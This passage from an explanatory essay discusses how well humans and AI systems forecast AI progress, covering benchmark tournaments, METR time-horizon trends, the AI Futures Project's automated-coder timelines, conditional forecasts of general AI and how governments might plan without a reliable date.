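typical error of the average = √(shared error² + individual error² / number of forecasters)

If the shared error is 10 points and each person's own error is 15, one forecaster will typically miss by 18 points, a crowd of 25 by 10.4, and a crowd of 100 by 10.1. This may be why Prieto, whose questions each had between 25 and 100 forecasters, found no link between accuracy and crowd size. If all the forecasters predict a return to the old trend, the median forecast will also be a return to that trend.

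Choosing forecasters by their record has worked less well for AI than for politics. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions, and in the XPT they did worse than domain experts on AI benchmarks. Selecting people with a record on AI questions may work better. In 2019 and 2020, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety specialists answered a separate series of questions and averaged 1.77, compared with 0.70 on the same scale for the later tournament's crowd. But only 11 of the series' questions about quantities had resolved, and the two groups answered different questions.

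There is even less evidence that forecasters on AI improve by arguing with one another. The XPT's superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts in later rounds, but perhaps because they had learned of Minerva's score, not because the experts had persuaded them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals, but those trials mostly concerned geopolitics, and Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions.

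### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasters can now also put the question to an AI system. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the main public comparison of AI and human forecasters, uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program writes the others from data series such as share prices and counts of protests. In 2024 the best models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and clearly worse than superforecasters.

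Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead over language models in October 2025. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, gives the superforecasters' score as 0.081.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on market questions. The claim of parity rests on a test of how surprising the observed gap would be if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value for Cassi AI's system was 0.41, which gives no reason to think its accuracy differed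 from theirs. The p-values for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is weaker support for parity because a real gap could easily produce such values.

Good Judgment's main objection is that the human forecasts used for comparison have not been updated. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, mostly working alone, and AI systems have since answered different questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

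The other objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the market price when they answer a market question, and GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the price each had seen. After allowing for the number of comparisons, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. On the benchmark's 100-point index, always answering 50% scores 50. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9.

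This weakens the claim that most AI systems forecast well on their own, but it doesn't refute the claim that the best ones match superforecasters. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest to beating the market price, scoring 5.7 and 4.7 points above the copying line, respectively.

A Metaculus tournament in early 2026 avoided both problems. Ten of the site's professional forecasters answered 99 live questions that AI systems also answered, and the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus reports that the AI team scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals, with a 95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual AI system. Teams of two to ten AI systems did better than the best system alone, but adding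 many weaker systems made the combined forecast worse.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system. The questions covered about four months, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches. The results are still good evidence that AI systems can compete with skilled people on short-range questions.

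Claims based on backtests deserve less trust. In a backtest, researchers ask a model about events that have already happened and try to keep the outcomes from it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways this fails:

- **The question reveals its answer.** Suppose researchers in 2025 reuse an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if they already know the outcome, it must be "no".
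- **Search engines return later information.** A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.
- **Training data runs past the stated cutoff.** A model can know about events that happened after the date its developer gives.
- **The model finds human forecasts.** People had been betting and explaining their reasoning on a Manifold question about an AI olympiad medal since 2023, so a model could match the crowd by copying it.

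The same problems would affect a backtest on AI progress. If researchers in 2026 can already grade the question of whether an AI will win olympiad gold before 2030, the answer must be "yes", because a "no" can't be confirmed until 2030.

### Whether AI can forecast AI

None of these results shows that AI systems can forecast AI progress. Metaculus listed AI as one of 17 categories in its spring tournament but did not report a separate score for it. The blog Astral Codex Ten argued in November 2026 that the best AI forecasters had made the same mistake as the best human forecasters. That summer, both had given only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem during the year.

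Astral Codex Ten describes two views of these failures. One is that the many misses may amount to one piece of bad luck, because AI capabilities rise together, so forecasters should keep their methods and expect the errors to even out. The other is that the usual method of starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly may work badly for AI. The bad-luck view was reasonable after the MATH result in 2022, but it is harder to hold now because forecasters had several chances to adjust and LEAP panellists' forecasts were still far too low in late 2025.

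If the usual forecasting method is at fault, AI systems that make forecasts may have the same problem. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sensible advice for most questions about politics but not for a benchmark whose record doubles in a year. Telling a model to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress apparently doesn't help. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the model just raises all its AI forecasts without working out what those views imply.

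*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on scientific advances in eight disciplines. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, no model was right more than 52.6% of the time, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. The models also dated advances too late, by five to 36 months on average. Part of that lateness comes from the test's design. The test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, and even a well-calibrated forecaster would look late on a set that excludes later ones.

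*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports the opposite error. It tested about 30 models on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse. On simulated epidemics, more capable models gave worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. On series that grew in a straight line before a similar crash, the correlation was +0.61. The stronger models identified exponential growth and raised their 90th percentiles to follow it. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, but its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

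METR's time horizon has also grown exponentially. A model that forecast continued rapid growth would have done well in 2025 and early 2026, but would be badly wrong if progress stalled. Yes-or-no questions would hide much of that error, because a Brier score can't exceed 1 however far the forecast is from the result. Tests of AI forecasters on AI progress should therefore require numerical ranges as well as probabilities.

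Writing enough questions for such a test is no longer the main obstacle. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), from the company FutureSearch, describes a system that wrote 1,499 questions and later resolved them with about 95% accuracy. Stronger models scored better, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.149 for GPT-5. On another set, breaking questions into smaller ones improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. The same system could presumably write hundreds of questions about AI benchmarks, but their outcomes would be correlated, so a single year of results would be weak evidence of skill.

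## How forecasters handle uncertainty over several years

A forecaster who expects exponential progress still has to choose a growth rate, and small differences in the rate become enormous within a few years. METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, was about 12 hours in February 2026. If it doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

12 hours × 2^(*t*/*d*)

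Published estimates of the doubling time run from about three months to seven.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 210 hours | about 3,500 hours | late 2027 |
| Four months | 96 hours | about 770 hours | mid-2028 |
| Seven months | about 40 hours | about 130 hours | mid-2030 |

Two thousand hours is roughly a year of full-time work. After two years, the slowest rate gives a horizon of just over three working weeks, and the fastest gives about 21 months.

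The ratio between the fastest and slowest forecasts grows about 5.2 times each year, so it is about 5 after one year and 27 after two. An error in the starting value stays proportionally the same. If the true horizon in February was six hours, every forecast in hours would be twice as long as it should be. The dates in the last column are only two and a half years apart, so the same uncertainty looks much smaller in a forecast of when something will happen than in a forecast of how large it will be.

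The 89-day figure is METR's January 2026 estimate for models released since 2024. The seven-month figure is the average since 2019, which Sarma and colleagues were still citing in early 2026. The four-month figure is close to the rates of 4 and 4.5 months that two forecasters at the AI Futures Project adopted in April. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives four months as the rate for METR's original plot.

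### What the measurements can support

A doubling time that fits past AI time horizons well may not apply to longer tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling in length makes a task equally harder. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a growth rate is estimated partly from a period when models' horizons were in that easier range, it will be too fast for later growth.

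METR's tasks in early 2026 couldn't have confirmed any of the two-year forecasts, because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. On 20 November it published an update with longer, more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend may hold mainly for work that software can check.

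In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the charts also greatly overstate what AI can do in real jobs. Using data that Google and OpenAI published about their own research, he estimates that the 80% horizon, the task length at which AI agents succeed 80% of the time, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's benchmark results gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts implied.

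He is probably right about the level, but the growth rate is less clear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The first rise is 1.05 in log-odds. Doubling the length of a task lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October, so the improvement equals about 1.5 to 2.3 doublings of task length in seven months, or one doubling every three to five months. This is a rough calculation from two groups of tasks, but it fits the faster published rates. In log-odds, success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which may be why the 80% horizon, which depends on short tasks, grew slowly.

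### From a date to a distribution

A forecaster who doesn't know the growth rate can publish a distribution of dates instead of a single date. The AI Futures Project does this for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI good enough at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

Its August 2026 report, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, includes a simple model that needs only three numbers. "Coding uplift" is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means no help. The model assumes that the amount above 1 doubles every *d* months. If uplift is *u* today and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, then

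months to wait = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. Each of the other rows in the table replaces one of these numbers with an alternative from the update.

| Assumption | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
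| Doubling time of 3.6 months, from surveys of Anthropic's staff | 15 months | Late 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Uplift today of only 1.04 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

The largest change comes from today's uplift, the one number researchers could in principle measure now. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April estimated theirs at 4 on average, which may well be too high.

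The project's full model can estimate the date from time horizons, coding uplift or AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model mixes the results. A mixture shows the range of possible outcomes, which an average does not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to the time horizon doubling every four months and 25% to each of the other two rates in the first table. Averaging the three growth rates gives a single forecast of about 720 hours after two years. The mixture has a similar median, 770 hours, but also shows a 25% chance of 130 hours and a 25% chance of 3,500.

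The three forecasters' overall distributions for the Automated Coder in August were very different.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's 10th percentile is two and a half years before his median, but his 90th is four decades after it. A forecaster leaves room for a slowdown in this way because computing power and the number of human researchers can't keep growing at recent rates indefinitely. If an Automated Coder doesn't arrive within a few years, each later year brings less progress, so the remaining probability is spread over many years.

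A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its forecast more certain. The project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily rise, especially if progress turned out to be slow. A slow year would rule out the early dates, which are close together, and leave the later ones, which are more spread out.

### Grading a scenario

A scenario, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, describes one possible course of events in detail. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that there is a trade-off between detail and probability. Specific statements are less likely to be true than vague ones, but more useful for working out how events might unfold. If a scenario contains ten independent developments, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%.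 A scenario will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, but it can still be a sensible guide.

For this reason, the project graded *AI 2027* on its pace instead of marking it right or wrong. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared each numerical prediction for 2025 with the outcome and found that overall progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this method worse. By July, new data had raised the overall figure to about 75%, and the August update gave the 70% to 90% mentioned earlier.

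These grades imply new dates for the scenario. Published in April 2025, it has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, these developments would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 90%, they would come after 23 to 37 months, between early 2027 and spring 2028. But the calculation assumes that everything moves at the same pace. Revenue ran well ahead of the scenario. Todd reports that the scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. However, Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times too long for real research tasks.

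The project had already conceded part of Naam's criticism. Its August update says that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project now prefers coding uplift, which avoids having to convert benchmark hours into real work, but much of the evidence for uplift comes from employees' estimates of their own productivity.

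### Revising a forecast in public

The AI Futures Project plans to revise its forecasts every quarter. A schedule helps because forecasters who revise only when they choose to may ignore evidence against their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Kokotajlo's estimate for general AI moved from about 2027 to about 2030. In April 2026, his median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027.

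The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company for the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate covers well-defined tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

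Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder because the AI must be good enough that the company would be willing to dismiss its human researchers too. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

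They reached the new dates in two ways. One was to extend several simple trends:

- recent progress in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments: July or September 2027
- the share of Anthropic's research that AI performs at different levels of independence: late 2027
- employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work: mid-2028

The other method was to filter their existing model. They ran it with many combinations of assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates, because it removed the runs in which the speed-up was growing fastest.

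Filtering is a standard way to learn from evidence, but it depends on the model being roughly right. If less than 4% of the runs survive, those runs may describe the world best, or they may match the observation for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw in their model but reached no firm conclusion. The agreement between their methods is also weaker support than it seems, because several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic.

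The 1.7 figure is very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is 2^0.8, or 1.74. The same calculation for METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.4. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration, and that its index covers tasks that are easy to check.

Outsiders can't do much to narrow this range, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Unlike the economists, METR saw the internal data,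 and according to Infobae it is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should have shortened but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, when the companies first described their internal progress. If he is right, part of November's revision was a delayed reaction to old evidence. Forecasters can check for this by seeing whether their revisions usually go in the same direction. If they do, each revision was probably too small.

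### Conditional dates for general AI

Forecasts of general AI cover longer periods and often depend on a condition that headlines leave out. LEAP's spring 2026 survey defined general AI as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

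The experts' median estimates were an 80% chance that general AI ever arrives and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it ever does. Multiplied together, these imply roughly a 40% chance of general AI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% some years later, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different experts.

Other forecasts have mostly moved earlier. Between the 2022 and 2024 AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of AI being able to do all tasks moved from 2060 to 2042, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2098. By Zvi's reasoning, a reader could have predicted the direction of the latest change, although each survey reached different researchers.

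Metaculus forecasts for general AI have moved both earlier and later. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's users once expected general AI in about 50 years, but by 2025 expected it in about five, or around 2030. In late July 2026, the site's median forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032, so the expected date seems to have moved about two years later. The size of that shift is uncertain because the five-year figure is rounded and covers more than one question.

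The AI Futures Project attaches a different condition to its August dates, which assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow development and the dates pass, nobody will be able to say whether the forecasts were wrong. But without the condition, the forecast would combine a prediction about technology with one about politics, and readers couldn't tell which had changed when the date moved.

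Conditional forecasts are easy to mistake for statements about cause and effect. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an election in which voters tend to replace the government when the economy is bad. A forecast of the economy "if the opposition wins" will then be gloomy even if the opposition would govern well. Similarly, governments are most likely to pause AI development after an alarming advance, so AI in 2030 might be more capable in worlds where they pause than in worlds where they don't, even though pausing slows development. To know the effect of a pause, a policymaker needs a forecast that compares worlds that were otherwise alike when governments made the decision.

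Forecasts of the effect of a change, such as a new policy, are hard to test because history happens only once. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test how well AI systems make these forecasts. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to measure the actual effect, then compare that with the forecast. It is unknown how well the results will carry over to real policy.

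### Judging a forecast before it resolves

The most direct way to judge a long-range forecast early is to ask questions that resolve sooner. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, so that decision-makers can give more weight to forecasters who do well. This assumes that skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones, which they point out may not be true. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when general AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts' or from earlier predictions that had failed.

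The XPT was designed partly to find out whether accurate short-range forecasters share a view of long-range risks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither people who fear a catastrophe nor people who dismiss one can therefore claim the better forecasting record.

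The result doesn't rule out a connection. With 169 participants, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so the study could have missed a weak one. An accuracy score from only 38 questions also depends heavily on luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variance in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. More of the tournament's 172 questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

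We can check forecasts for consistency before we know whether they were right. Someone who gives general AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives by 2100, has to give it a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. If the same person says 25% when asked directly, at least one of the three answers is wrong. Similarly, nobody should expect a superhuman researcher before an Automated Coder if the researcher must be able to do everything the coder can. These checks can help find careless forecasters, but not accurate ones, because someone who gives every advance in AI a zero chance is also consistent.

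A third approach is to reward people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In reciprocal scoring, organisers split skilled forecasters into groups and pay each person according to how closely their answer matches another group's median. If everyone expects the other group to try to be accurate, the best strategy is to do the same. Organisers can then pay forecasters within weeks for careful work on a question about 2100.

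However, this method also rewards errors that everyone shares. In 2022 the XPT's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of AI winning olympiad gold by 2025. A participant who privately believed 20% would have scored better by answering 2%, although 20% was much closer to what happened. Most forecasts of AI benchmarks have been too low, so the method is riskier for AI than for subjects in which individual mistakes cancel out.

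LEAP's general AI question has some of the same risk, because the panel's own future opinion settles it. This avoids the need for a precise test of general AI written decades in advance. But forecasters who expect the panel to be slow to recognise general AI should give a later date than their estimate of when it will exist.

### Planning without a reliable date

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues argue that governments can prepare for advanced AI without agreeing on when it will arrive. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without settling how likely one is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and badly prepared for, and the report proposes treating AI forecasts in the same way. RAND discloses that language models drafted most of the report, and that its researchers directed, checked and revised the text.

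Some preparations, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, are useful in almost every scenario. Others make sense only if advanced AI is near, and governments should say so openly. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat even before anyone sells it. Support for workers can wait until employment measurably changes, provided that the government has already built the programmes to deliver it.

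The report's reassessment triggers are events meant to prompt planners to reopen their assumptions. Besides multiweek software projects, it suggests the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. But it warns against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic policy change. Governments find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance, and people argue about its importance once AI crosses it.

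This caution is reasonable, but it weakens the triggers. If crossing one only starts a discussion, officials who prefer to wait can keep discussing. A compromise would be to commit in advance to a review by a fixed date and leave the decision open.

Scenario planning also leaves out probabilities, which planners need to judge expensive preparations, though not cheap ones. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if general AI arrived by 2030. It is worth the money if the chance of that is above 5%, but a planner who knows only that the scenario is "plausible" can't tell whether it is. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any spending, and that spending on unlikely scenarios leaves less money for present problems.

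The triggers will also be difficult to measure. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35% of those for launching one, and 25% of those for writing the code that runs finished models. Whether AI has automated half of the company's research depends on how much weight each kind of work gets. A government would need to set those weights before the figure approached 50%, and companies would need to report unredacted data.
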